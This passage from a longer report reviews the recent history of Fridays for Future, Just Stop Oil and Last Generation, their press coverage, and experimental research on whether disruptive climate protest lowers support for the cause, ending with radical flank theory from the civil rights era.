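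The movement recovered only partly. By the German chapter's own counts, about 620,000 people joined its strike in September 2021, two days before a federal election, and about 250,000 joined in September 2023. Between those strikes, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and rising energy prices pushed climate change down the political agenda, and small groups such as Last Generation drew much of the remaining attention. Extinction Rebellion shrank over roughly the same period, so disruptive tactics can hardly be the main reason climate groups lost participants.

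A dispute over Gaza then divided the movement. On 20 October 2023, about two weeks after Hamas's attack on Israel, Thunberg posted a photograph of herself with a sign reading "Stand with Gaza" and called for a ceasefire. Critics objected that the post did not mention the Israeli victims, and she later said she condemned the attack. Days afterwards, the movement's international Instagram account accused Israel of genocide and Western media of brainwashing their audiences. The German chapter said the account did not speak for it. Luisa Neubauer, its best-known activist, publicly criticised Thunberg's silence about the Jewish victims. In November, a man took the microphone from Thunberg at a climate march in Amsterdam, saying he had come for a climate demonstration, not a political view.

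The loose structure that had helped the movement spread made this dispute hard to contain. No central body could set the movement's position on the war, and a post from one account could damage chapters that had never seen it. The chapters still differ. The website of Fridays For Future Austria, which also hosts its *Großstreik* (2026) appeal, has a statement on "genocide in Palestine", a description the German chapter had distanced itself from in 2023. It is difficult to say how much support the movement lost over the dispute. In Germany, most of the fall in turnout had already happened by then.

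### The movement in 2025 and 2026

The German chapter held nationwide strikes in February 2025, shortly before another federal election, and again that September. In 2026 it concentrated on the summer's extreme heat. ntv's *Fridays For Future kündigt wegen Hitze kurzfristig Demo an* (2026) reported an evening demonstration in Berlin that the group called at short notice during a June heatwave. A few days later, activists stood outside Berlin's state parliament and announced further protests ahead of elections (Plarre, *Fridays for Future macht mobil*, 2026). In its appeal for the autumn strike, *Klimastreik 13.11.2026* (2026), Fridays for Future said that the summer had killed 16,000 people in Germany.

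That strike brought out tens of thousands of people in about 70 towns and cities on 13 November, during the UN climate summit, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Klimabewegung Fridays for Future mobilisiert bundesweit Zehntausende* (2026). Böhm (2026) reports in *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen* that about 3,000 people took part in Hamburg, and that the protests in both cities were smaller than in earlier years but more confrontational in tone. Participants in Hamburg were asked to arrange themselves into letters telling Chancellor Friedrich Merz that he had a responsibility. Only hundreds took part across the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Hunderte Teilnehmende bei «Klimastreiks» in Rheinland-Pfalz* (2026). Many Germans had felt the heat themselves that summer, but this evidently did not bring turnout back to its 2019 level.

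Austria's movement seems to have held up better. Organisers estimated that 10,000 people marched in Vienna on 16 October 2026, about a third of the researchers' estimate for September 2019. News.at's *"Fridays For Future"-Klimastreik nach Rekordhitze* (2026) lists demands much more specific than Thunberg's original appeal, including a legally binding target of climate neutrality by 2040. The march set off at half past two on a Friday afternoon, when many pupils would have finished school anyway.

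Thunberg now spends much of her time on other causes. In 2025 she joined two flotillas that tried to reach Gaza, and in October 2026 she appeared at French student protests over school conditions (Euronews, *Greta Thunberg joins France student protests against school conditions*, 2026).

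## Small groups and spectacle: Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

Just Stop Oil and Last Generation needed a few dozen people at most, one concrete demand and an action striking enough to lead the news, whereas Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future depended on crowds. This approach brought them more coverage than much larger organisations, but most of it was hostile and little of it explained what they wanted.

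### The method

A handful of people can block a street for a few hours, and The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* notes that such blockades get more media coverage than mass demonstrations. The group needs only a few people willing to be arrested, and it can repeat the action elsewhere the next morning. The demand is usually something a government could grant with one decision, such as refusing new oil licences.

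Insulate Britain was the first British group to work like this. In September 2021 its supporters began sitting down on the M25, the motorway around London, to demand state-funded home insulation. Berglund and colleagues, who include Colin Davis, cite his earlier finding that the protests increased attention to insulation. Just Stop Oil adopted the method a few months later with a different demand.

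Similar groups soon appeared elsewhere, such as Återställ Våtmarker (Restore Wetlands) in Sweden. Many are linked through the A22 network, an international alliance of these campaigns, and many have received some of their funding from the Climate Emergency Fund, an American organisation that supports disruptive climate activism. Last Generation changed its demands several times. It first wanted a law against food waste, then a speed limit of 100 km/h on motorways and a cheap national ticket for public transport. In mid-2024 it had an estimated 500 to 600 members and relied mainly on donations, according to DW's *Germany's Last Generation aims to revive climate protests*.

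The German blockades were small, frequent and timed for the rush hour. *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) counted 619 Last Generation protests in 78 cities during 2022 and 2023, using a database compiled from news reports. The median protest had ten participants, and more than 80% took place on weekdays. The group rarely announced its protests in advance, so the police took longer to clear the road.

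The true number was probably much higher. Berlin police counted 550 protests in the city in 2023 alone, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany’s Last Generation climate activists announce strategy change, ditch roadblock protests*, while the database has fewer than 180 there that year. The police may have counted each blocked junction separately, but journalists probably also found many blockades too routine to report.

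### From oil terminals to Wimbledon

Just Stop Oil formed in February 2022 and concentrated on oil terminals that April. It then shifted to more public targets, both because the oil companies had obtained injunctions and to get more news coverage. In *Just Stop Oil may be reviled*, Nadel quotes an activist who was tired of hearing that the group should protest at refineries: "I’ve locked myself to an oil tanker for 36 hours. Nothing." When the activist's best friend threw soup on a Van Gogh, the group was in the news for months. Data from Social Change Lab, the research group Nadel runs, suggest that the most disruptive and apparently senseless actions usually get the most coverage.

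In October 2022, Just Stop Oil supporters threw soup at *Sunflowers* in the National Gallery. Later that month, Last Generation activists threw mashed potatoes at a Monet in Potsdam. Glass protected both paintings. From 7 to 10 November, Just Stop Oil supporters climbed gantries over the M25 (Garden Court Chambers, *Six Just Stop Oil protestors found not guilty*). Two or three people on a gantry can stop the traffic without sitting in front of it.

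In the summer of 2023 the group concentrated on televised events. Its supporters threw jigsaw pieces onto a court at Wimbledon and interrupted the Ashes cricket series, the London Pride parade and the BBC Proms. That October two young supporters, one of them an Oxford student, sprayed orange paint over the Radcliffe Camera, an 18th-century library in the city, about two weeks after the government approved the Rosebank oil field in the North Sea. A judge did not sentence them until September 2026, according to Just Stop Oil (2026).

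In June 2024, Just Stop Oil supporters sprayed orange cornstarch on Stonehenge. Many headlines about the protest left out what it was about, Helena Rauxloh observed in a conference talk reported by the media research blog Snurb (2024). The group also planned to glue people to the runway at Manchester Airport that August as part of a co-ordinated European action, but its activists never reached the runway (Index on Censorship, 2025).

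Last Generation also sprayed the Brandenburg Gate orange, but road blockades remained its main tactic. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called its methods "completely nutty", according to AP's *Climate activists in Germany to abandon gluing themselves to streets* (2024).

### What British newspapers printed

Berglund and colleagues made the most thorough study of Just Stop Oil's publicity. They used Factiva, a news database, to count how often British print media mentioned the group from March 2022 to March 2025, and compared this with the counts for Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Extinction Rebellion. They then examined how the database classified the articles, what words journalists used for the activists and whom they quoted. To measure public opinion, they combined published YouGov polls with two surveys of their own.

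Just Stop Oil received considerably more coverage than any of the other three organisations. Mentions peaked in October 2022, after the soup protest, and in July 2023, during the sports protests. The database's most common label for the articles was "Civil Unrest", followed by "Crime/Legal Action". "Tennis" appeared almost as often as "Climate Change". "Domestic Politics" was also common, but the articles with that label mostly discussed how to deal with the protesters.

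One benefit of the sports coverage was that people who read only the sports pages came across climate change more often, although usually in articles criticising the protesters. In July 2023, 427 sports articles mentioned climate change, compared with a monthly average of 157 between 2021 and 2024.

The Daily Mail, which has the highest paid circulation of any British newspaper, also covered Just Stop Oil the most. Berglund and colleagues found the word "eco-zealots" in 32% of its articles mentioning the group between March 2023 and March 2025. They read a tenth of the Mail articles that contained none of the insults on their list and found some neutral reports but no supportive comment. During the same period, the Mail wrote warmly about people who sawed down cameras used to enforce London's charge on polluting vehicles, calling one a "masked maverick", so it evidently did not object to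 lawbreaking in itself. The Guardian's coverage was more balanced and sometimes supportive, and it published several pieces by Just Stop Oil members.

Much of this coverage fits the protest paradigm. Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee described the pattern in a 1984 study of Hong Kong newspapers, and later researchers have found it in many countries. Reporters may treat protest as disorder without being hostile to it. Arrests are easy to verify, the police have a press office, and drivers stuck in traffic are usually willing to talk. The protesters' argument takes longer to explain and doesn't change from one protest to the next.

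Coverage of this kind is normal for British protests. *Troublemakers in the streets*, a study of 27,496 articles from eight national newspapers over 26 years, found that a stable majority used frames linked to the protest paradigm. A growing number of articles, including some that used those frames, also presented protesters as legitimate. Coverage of Just Stop Oil moved in the opposite direction as the campaign went on.

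Berglund and colleagues hand-coded 60 randomly chosen articles from April 2022 and June 2023. The great majority of the April 2022 articles quoted activists. By June 2023 that share had roughly halved, and journalists were quoting many more politicians, members of the public and affected institutions. The public and the institutions were overwhelmingly critical. The sample is small, and the group's targets had also changed, from oil terminals, where the reason for a blockade is almost obvious, to events such as a cricket match, where readers need to be told the reason for the disruption.

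### Attention for the group and attention for the demand

About 14% of the articles on Just Stop Oil mentioned oil and gas licences, the subject of its demand. The share reached just over a third in August 2023. The total number of articles mentioning licences, with or without the group, also rose, from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. Coverage of Just Stop Oil rose over the same period, often slightly earlier, and coverage of the two continued to rise and fall together in the following months.

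Berglund and colleagues think this was unlikely to be pure coincidence, and they are probably right. But a correlation cannot show how much of the increase the protests caused. In late spring 2023 the two main parties took opposite sides on new licences, which would have produced many articles without any protests. Ministers also attacked Labour by linking it to Just Stop Oil, so the party dispute generated coverage of the group as well. The time lag is only weak evidence that the protests led to the coverage. Wimbledon takes place in July regardless of government policy, and licences were bound to get heavy coverage in August, after ministers defended issuing new ones at the end of July.

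In the months when Just Stop Oil received the most coverage, coverage of oil and gas licences did not rise with it, because reporters focused on the group itself. By then its demand was old news, while each day there was a new arrest, an angry spectator or a minister promising tougher laws to report.

Hostile editors cannot fully explain why news coverage mentioned Just Stop Oil's demand less often, because the same thing happened in the Guardian, a sympathetic newspaper. In April 2022, 19 of its 27 articles on the group stated the demand clearly. In June 2023, only two of 34 did. Most of the others dealt with measures against the protests, the group's connections with Labour and the green-energy businessman Dale Vince, or the England cricketer who had carried an activist off the pitch.

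### What the public knew and thought

In late July 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked 250 people on the survey platform Prolific whether they had heard of Just Stop Oil and what it wanted. Eighty-three percent had heard of it, but only 17 people, or 7%, could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The sample did not represent the whole population, and the marking was fairly strict, since respondents had to say that the group opposed new fossil-fuel production, not that it wanted an immediate end to all fossil-fuel use. The group's name did not help, because it suggests the second demand. Even so, the result is poor for a group that had just had one of its two busiest months in the press and whose demand ministers were publicly attacking.

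At about the same time, the researchers commissioned a YouGov survey designed to represent the public. Most of the 16% who viewed the group favourably were on the left. Among Labour voters, 33% liked it, compared with 4% of Conservative voters. People were much less divided over climate change itself, and 74% of those who had voted Conservative in 2019 agreed that it was an important issue.

Support for a ban on new licences fell in 2023 but later recovered. Supporters outnumbered opponents in May, the two sides were level in June, and opponents were ahead by July. By February 2025 supporters led again, by roughly the same margin as in May 2023. Labour and Liberal Democrat voters had moved slightly towards a ban while Conservatives turned against it, as one would expect if people were following their party's position. Irritation with the protesters would not explain this pattern as well,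 because they annoyed plenty of Labour voters too.

Opinion in these polls was also rather weak, with between 22% and 29% of respondents choosing "don't know". In the researchers' own survey, 40% of women chose it, compared with 17% of men. Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil had no discernible effect on opinion about climate change or licences. Nobody can say whether the parties would have taken the same positions without the group.

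### Last Generation in the German media

*Media coverage of climate activist groups in Germany* (Dablander, Wimmer and Haslbeck, 2025) compares coverage of a disruptive group, Last Generation, with coverage of a conventional one, Fridays for Future. It uses 4,216 online articles from 2022 and 2023 that were mainly about one of the two groups. Last Generation was the subject of 85% of them. The researchers had the language model GPT-4 answer 18 questions about each article, and checked its answers against those of three people on a sample of 60 articles.

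| Share of articles that... | Last Generation | Fridays for Future |
|---|---|---|
| Were at least broadly about climate change | 63.6% | 97.3% |
| Mentioned risks of climate change | 14.1% | 45.3% |
| Mentioned solutions | 21.8% | 49.9% |
| Mentioned disruption | 93.4% | 25.5% |
| Quoted activists | 43.6% | 84.4% |
| Portrayed the group as violent | 49.8% | 9.1% |

Articles on Last Generation were thus much less likely to contain anything about the climate, but there were nearly six times as many of them as articles on Fridays for Future. Multiplying the shares by the number of articles gives about 1.8 times as many on Last Generation that mentioned climate risks, and about 2.5 times as many that mentioned solutions. A group that cares only about how often the subject appears might accept this trade-off. The calculation leaves out how the other articles affected the group's reputation, and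 some of them may have displaced better reporting on the climate.

The left-leaning Taz portrayed activists as violent in 23% of its articles on the two groups, compared with 74% for the right-leaning tabloid Bild. Bild used a derogatory term in 86% of its articles about Last Generation, most often *Klimakleber*, or "climate gluer".

Hendrik Meyer and colleagues at the University of Hamburg found a similar contrast in 6,632 articles from 21 German news sources (*From disruptive protests to disrupted news frames*, 2025). All types of media framed Last Generation mainly in terms of "extremism" and "criminality". In *Study of the month*, a series on the university's climate communication blog, Climate Matters, Meyer suggests that obstructing cars may offend Germans' moral sense much as violence does elsewhere. That is a guess, but it would help explain why even sympathetic outlets dwelt on whether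 the blockades were acceptable. Mayrhofer and colleagues also found much more anger in articles and reader comments about Last Generation than in those about Fridays for Future, although most texts about either group contained little.

On social media the attention was even more lopsided. In another instalment of Climate Matters' *Study of the Month*, Meyer's team describes an analysis of about five million German-language posts on Twitter, now X, from January 2022 to June 2023. Posts about Last Generation drew nearly ten times as much engagement as posts about Fridays for Future. The debate about Fridays for Future was 71% supportive, compared with 53% for Last Generation. Opponents were responsible for most of the abuse, and used toxic language twice as often towards supporters as among themselves. Twitter users are not typical Germans, so these percentages are a poor measure of public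 opinion, but they do show that blockades gave right-wing users something to organise against.

### How the campaigns stopped, and one restarted

Last Generation gave up gluing and road blockades in January 2024. It said that its numbers had grown enormously and that it would now hold "disobedient assemblies", larger gatherings at which people could choose how much legal risk to take. By then Berlin prosecutors had opened 3,700 proceedings against its activists in two years. Members told The Ecologist that the police had learned to station officers at key junctions, and that journalists had lost interest because "the same stories were told over and over again". Tactics that depend on news coverage become less effective with repetition, and a group of a few hundred people has few alternatives.

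The new tactic did not restore the group's prominence, nor did running in the June 2024 European election, where it won 0.3% of the German vote. In December 2024 it announced that it was dropping its name, which referred to the last generation before the climate's tipping points, thresholds beyond which changes such as the melting of ice sheets become hard to reverse. Co-founder Carla Hinrichs said that nobody could be sure anymore that those thresholds were still ahead (Wettengel (2024), in *German Last Generation climate activist group drops name*).

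The group split in early 2025, partly over its centralised leadership and partly over sabotage. Neue Generation (New Generation) kept the leadership structure and open civil disobedience, but now campaigns for a citizens' "Parliament of the People". Widerstands-Kollektiv (Resistance Collective) lets local groups choose their own tactics, which have included painting cycle lanes and deflating SUV tyres, and its members try to avoid arrest. Freie Universität Berlin's *New Movement* (June 2025) cited Neue Generation's blockade of the building of Springer, which publishes Bild, as evidence that civil disobedience still attracted media attention.

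Just Stop Oil presented its ending as a victory. In a statement of 27 March 2025, reprinted in The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025), the group said it would be "hanging up the hi vis", the orange vests its supporters wore, because its demand was now government policy. This does not show that the protests influenced the policy. The group also had other reasons to stop, including more than 2,000 arrests and what The Week's *Why Just Stop Oil finally stopped*, quoting the Guardian, calls a "state crackdown on protest". Supporters took off their vests at a last march in London on 26 April, according to Gold Radio's *Direct action group Just Stop Oil holds final protest* (2025).

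Just Stop Oil returned to protest after a 17-month break on 2 September 2026, when about 60 people blocked the road outside Parliament during Andy Burnham's first Prime Minister's Questions as prime minister. Some were apparently glued to the road. Huck's *Just Stop Oil holds first protest in 17 months* reports that they left a lane clear for emergency vehicles. The police arrested 62 people. Socialist Worker's *Just Stop Oil returns, data centre campaign hots up* (2026) explains that Burnham was considering whether to allow drilling at two North Sea fields, Rosebank and Jackdaw, which already had licences. A ban on new licences would therefore not stop either project. Just Stop Oil now wants the government to reject all further oil and gas developments and to support an international treaty to phase out fossil fuels, which no minister could deliver with a single decision.

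## Does disliking the protesters reduce support for the cause?

People who read about a disruptive protest usually think worse of the protesters than people who read about a peaceful one. The evidence is less clear on whether they also think worse of the cause. They usually did in the experiments that introduced the term "activist's dilemma". In most later studies of climate protest they did not, but in the largest climate experiment they did.

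### The activist's dilemma

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) defines a protest as extreme if observers see it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, so a protest can be extreme without breaking any law. The researchers ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Participants learned about a movement that used more or less extreme tactics, then said how much they supported it. The movements included animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump movements, and the extreme tactics included blocking highways and vandalising property.

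In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its tactics were more extreme. In five of them, dislike of the tactics also reduced support for the movement's central aim. Sympathisers reacted much like everyone else. For example, according to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer teaches, conservatives became less favourable towards anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic entrance, and liberals towards anti-Trump protesters who delayed cars heading to one of his campaign events.

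Feinberg and colleagues explain the loss of support as a chain of reactions. Observers consider the tactic immoral, so they feel less emotional connection to the movement. They then identify with it less, meaning they are less likely to see its members as people like themselves, and so support it less. Participants' answers in the last three experiments fitted this sequence. Random assignment provides good evidence that the tactics caused the loss of support, but it cannot confirm the order of the steps, because the researchers measured moral judgement and identification without manipulating them. Someone who has already turned against a movement may call its tactics immoral for that reason.

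The dilemma arises because extreme tactics also raise awareness and put pressure on institutions, as earlier research had found. Activists may not realise there is a trade-off. In a pilot study by the same researchers, all but seven of 121 activists were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they generally expected these tactics to increase public support.

According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), radical climate activists hope to raise awareness, recruit people and build support for policies, but usually don't care how much people like them or their protests. This attitude makes sense only if the public can dislike the protesters without turning against the policies.

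### Experiments on climate protest

A march and a blockade differ in legality, size and location as well as in how much they disrupt, so it is hard to tell which difference people react to. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, therefore kept almost everything except the disruption the same. In June 2023 they showed 1,698 people in Germany one of three versions of an invented news story about an unannounced climate protest beside the Ministry of Transport in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park next to the ministry, in another they blocked the adjacent street, and in the third they blocked the street and a driver used violence against them.

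Average support for the action, on a scale from 1 to 11, was 8.0 for the protest in the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the attack. Support for the protesters' demands was practically the same in all three groups, and so were voting intentions. The participants were volunteers, mostly male and more left-wing than the German population, but the pattern was similar among right-leaning voters and regular drivers.

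*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) found the same split in the United States. The researchers gave 2,856 people a news report about either a legal march against offshore oil drilling or an act of civil disobedience against it that ended in arrests. People who read about the march supported the activists much more, but the two groups had similar views on whether the country should expand offshore drilling. The data were about eight times as likely if the form of protest made no difference to opinion on drilling as if it did.

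*Do Words Matter?* (Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma, 2026) measured support through donations rather than stated opinions. In the experiment, 1,907 people in Britain earned up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of digits, then read about either a moderate or a radical climate protest and chose how much of their earnings to give to a climate charity. Those who read about the radical protest rated the activists' behaviour as less acceptable, at 42 out of 100 compared with 58. They gave away 20.9% of their earnings, compared with 22.1% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the experiment could have missed a true difference of less than about four percentage points, nearly a fifth of the average donation.

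In one case, disruption even seemed to help the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian psychology students and a politically representative sample of 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or a blockade in which activists also spray-painted the building. Both samples judged the blockade activists more immoral, identified with them less and supported them less, much as Feinberg and colleagues would predict.

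The British participants also answered detailed questions about climate change. Those who had read about the blockade were more concerned about the climate and more inclined to act than those who had read about the rally. Nylund suggests that people may separate the activists from the cause more readily with climate change than with other movements. Support for climate action may also be so well established that irritation with protesters cannot easily reduce it.

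*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* provides the strongest evidence against this view, from an experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people in France. Some participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, those who read about the extreme actions were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of climate policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies. These effects were larger for more extreme actions.

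The control group matters because most of the other experiments compare a disruptive protest only with a milder one. A blockade might win less support than a march and still do no harm compared with no protest. Bugden (2020), in *Does Climate Protest Work?*, also used a control group but reached a different result. Among 1,421 Americans, marches increased support for the climate movement among Democrats and independents, while civil disobedience increased it only among Democrats. Both effects appeared only among people who were most certain that humans cause climate change. Republicans, the group most likely to resent the protesters, did not react to either kind of protest.

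### Just Stop Oil in April 2022

YouGov ran surveys for Social Change Lab around the time of Just Stop Oil's first major actions, so they measured reactions to real protests. The third survey took place on 19 April 2022, after most of the protests. Respondents rated three of the group's goals without being told whose they were: ending exploration for new fossil fuels, granting no new oil and gas licences, and requiring fossil-fuel companies to spend their profits on the move to a low-carbon economy. Average support on a seven-point scale was 4.61 before the protests and 4.67 afterwards, a change that was not statistically significant. The margin of error ranged from a very small loss to a small gain, so a large fall in support is unlikely.

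In the last survey, 18% of respondents supported the protests and 56% opposed them. Support was 34% among Labour voters and 5% among Conservative voters. Despite this opposition, the public did not become noticeably less favourable to what the protesters wanted, at least over three weeks.

The protests got less attention than Social Change Lab had expected, partly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine dominated the news. British Google searches for Just Stop Oil peaked that spring at only 3% of Extinction Rebellion's peak. In the last survey, 38% of respondents had heard nothing about the protests. If people who had noticed them became slightly less supportive, including those who had not would have made the average change smaller. Other events may also have hidden an effect, as in any before-and-after survey.

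The share of people who said they were likely to take part in climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%. Social Change Lab treats this as weak evidence because, after a correction for the number of questions tested, chance alone would produce such a difference about one time in 11. Respondents did not become more willing to commit civil disobedience.

### Targets, damage and bystanders

People have clear preferences about the targets of protest. Dolan (2024), in *New study reveals public's feelings on climate protest tactics and targets*, describes a survey in which Nic Badullovich and colleagues asked 380 Americans to rate 16 possible targets. Respondents rated fossil-fuel companies, their chief executives and federal officials who promote fossil fuels as the most acceptable, and commuters, ordinary people and museums that take no fossil-fuel money as the least acceptable.

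These preferences have been harder to detect in reactions to a particular protest. Nylund and colleagues set half of their protests at the headquarters of a fossil-fuel company and half at a shopping centre or department store. The target made no difference to what participants thought of the activists. Nylund suggests that people may see the company's employees as ordinary people too, or may not hold the company especially responsible for climate change. In a follow-up by Badullovich's team, 391 people read about protests that the first group had considered either more or less appropriate. Support for the climate movement did not differ significantly, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

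The experiments provide little evidence that activists become more popular by protesting at oil terminals instead of cricket matches, although they often hear this advice. Choosing a target connected to their cause may still help them get quoted in the press, since newspapers quoted Just Stop Oil's activists more often during the oil terminal blockades.

Inconvenience to bystanders probably matters more than the official target. The protesters in the German experiment were next to the ministry responsible for transport policy, yet support for their action fell by about two points when they blocked the street. Blocking a street is also more clearly illegal than standing in a park, which may explain part of the drop. Joly and colleagues argue that drivers look like hostages in a conflict between the protesters and the government, so even people who agree with the demands may side with the drivers.

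Participants shown a news story in which a driver attacked the protesters did not become more sympathetic to them. Research on the American civil rights movement had suggested that they might, because coverage of violence against peaceful protesters helped that movement. However, the attack in the story was fairly mild because the researchers thought it unethical to show participants anything worse.

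Violence by protesters reduces support more consistently than disruption does. Joly and colleagues review experiments in which bombings and window smashing reduced support compared with nonviolent protest, while experiments on sit-ins, occupations and blockades gave conflicting results. The effect of property damage seems to fall between the two. Damaging infrastructure was the most extreme action in the French experiment and reduced support the most.

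The public's reaction to a protest depends on more than the damage it causes. Badullovich's respondents rated throwing soup at artworks among the least appropriate of 16 tactics, alongside physical assault and breaking into buildings, although glass had protected *Sunflowers* when protesters threw soup at it. People may be reacting to the apparent contempt for something they value.

### When scientists protest

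Scientists are among the most trusted people in many countries, so their presence might make a protest seem more reasonable. Dablander and colleagues tested this by adding an invented environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, to some versions of their news report. He endorsed the protest in some and joined it in others. Neither made readers support the activists more, oppose drilling more, or consider the protest less radical.

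Dr Fraser's credibility did not seem to suffer when he joined the protest instead of just endorsing it. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, point out that the experiment had no version in which Dr Fraser had no public involvement in activism. They therefore asked 636 Americans to read about two environmental scientists. One had recently been arrested for helping to block a railway line, and the other only taught and did research.

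Participants rated the arrested scientist's expertise at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 6.2 for the other scientist, a medium-sized effect of 0.63 standard deviations. They also trusted other scientists in the same field slightly less, by 0.25 standard deviations. In an earlier experiment with 491 people, attending rallies and writing to politicians had a much smaller effect on a scientist's perceived competence.

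The missing comparison explains why the two teams reached different results about the individual scientist, but it does not fully explain their results about the profession. Dablander and colleagues asked all their participants, including those whose report mentioned no scientist, how much they trusted environmental scientists in general, and found strong evidence of no effect. Thürmer and colleagues asked about a narrower field, and their participants had just compared an activist with a non-activist, which may have made the activism seem more important than it would to someone reading a single news story. Readers trusted the arrested scientist less, but still rated this person well above the midpoint of the scale.

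### Why the studies disagree

Mayrhofer and colleagues offer one explanation for the conflicting results. Studies that find harm have mostly used invented groups that participants read about once, so they capture a first reaction of annoyance or threat. Participants in studies of real groups may have heard about those groups many times. Some have become used to the protests, and others have stopped paying attention. Mayrhofer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which negative effects on attitudes faded within months and sometimes reversed.

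*Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, a field study of protests in Germany, found no backfire from confrontational tactics. In a German experiment by Joly and colleagues, 23% of participants who read about a protest in a park later said that the activists had blocked a street. After more than a year of news about Last Generation's blockades, some readers apparently assumed that any climate protest involved one. The researchers acknowledge that a short text may not be enough to override such impressions.

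But reading about a protest once does not always reduce support for the cause. Participants in the American drilling experiment, the British donation experiment and Nylund's studies also read one description, and their support for climate action did not measurably fall. Just Stop Oil was little known in April 2022, and Social Change Lab did not ask about it in the first survey because few people were likely to have heard of it. Most respondents were therefore reacting to a new group, yet support for its goals held up. First exposure alone cannot explain why people sometimes turn against the cause, though it may explain why they dislike protesters so strongly.

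Sample size may partly explain the different results. The French experiment was large enough to detect small losses of support that Nylund's or Joly's might have missed. But the American drilling experiment was also large, and its data favoured no effect. The questions differed too. A person may keep the same view of offshore drilling, which Americans have argued about for years, while becoming less willing to accept a new carbon tax. No experiment has yet tested this by asking the same people both kinds of question. The evidence suggests that disruptive climate protest reliably makes the protesters less popular and sometimes slightly reduces support for the cause, but that a large loss is unlikely.

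Hostile coverage may do as much harm as the tactic itself. Bechtoldt and colleagues gave half of their participants a negatively worded report and the rest a neutral one. Those who read the negative report gave away 20.2% of their earnings, compared with 22.9% among those who read the neutral one. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was larger than that between the radical and moderate protests. Most experiments use neutral descriptions, which may make their results too favourable to groups that newspapers routinely attack. Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same* notes that Feinberg and colleagues also acknowledged the artificial setting, but said it could make the results too pessimistic, for example by leaving out violent state repression that might turn opinion in the protesters' favour.

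Experiments also give every protest the same size of audience. James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab, objects in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that a radical action in the real world reaches far more people than a moderate one, so it could have a larger total effect even if it persuades a smaller share of them. This argument works only if the average effect on each person is positive. If a march makes each viewer slightly more supportive and a blockade has half that effect, the blockade gains more support in total when its audience is ten times as large. If the blockade makes each viewer less supportive, as in the French experiment, a larger audience increases the loss of support.

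## How a radical flank could help or harm moderates

Protesters whom the public dislikes may still help moderate groups in their movement, or may damage those groups' reputation along with their own. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about which is more likely. Much of their early evidence came from the American women's and civil rights movements.

### From Freeman to Haines

The political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the term "radical flank" in her 1975 book *The Politics of Women's Liberation*. She argued that revolutionary feminist groups made other feminists look respectable by comparison. According to Chenoweth and Schock's *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), Freeman thought socialist and lesbian feminists had strengthened the bargaining position of mainstream groups such as the National Organization for Women. In the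 feminist magazine *Chrysalis*, Freeman (1978) recommended that some groups apply pressure while others conciliate, without having to answer for each other.

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" and tested the idea on the civil rights movement in a 1984 article and a 1988 book. He argued that moderate organisations had benefited from the turmoil black militants created and could not have achieved as much without it. Many people believed instead that the militants had provoked a white backlash that hurt the moderates.

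### The civil rights funding study

Haines's main evidence was data on what he called exogenous income, the money organisations received from outside sources such as individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. If the radicals had damaged the moderates' reputation, outsiders should have given the moderates less. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of his book, lists the seven organisations Haines studied. They ranged from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), which Haines considered the most radical.

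The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's rose sharply during the 1960s. After 1965, outside income generally fell for SNCC and for the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), the second most radical group on the list. Haines concluded that the radicals had driven white donors towards the moderates.

About 46% of the income data was estimated or missing, partly because CORE and Martin Luther King Jr.'s Southern Christian Leadership Conference would not release complete records. The figures for moderate groups such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) were more complete, so the rise in the moderates' income is better established than the fall in the radicals' income. Morgan also questions the choice of organisations, because Haines discusses the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers as radicals but has no income figures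 for either.

The timing is another problem for the theory, because the moderates' income began to rise three years before activists founded SNCC and nine years before "Black Power" became a national slogan. Haines could reply that radicalism is relative, and that boycotts and sit-ins looked radical at the time. He points out that white Americans had once regarded the NAACP as radical. But that reply makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any growing movement contains some group more radical than the rest.

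Donors may also have had other reasons to give more. Civil rights became a major national issue in these years, which could have raised income for moderates and radicals alike. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% to 40% of the Ford Foundation's domestic programme spending between 1965 and 1970. The foundation had new leaders, and its staff were pressing for more support for racial justice. Urban unrest may have influenced both groups, so this case doesn't rule out a flank effect, but many things changed at once.

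Causation could also run in reverse, with moderates' success leading to radical tactics. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) note in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that activists may turn to radical tactics because a moderate group is already attracting most of the attention and support.

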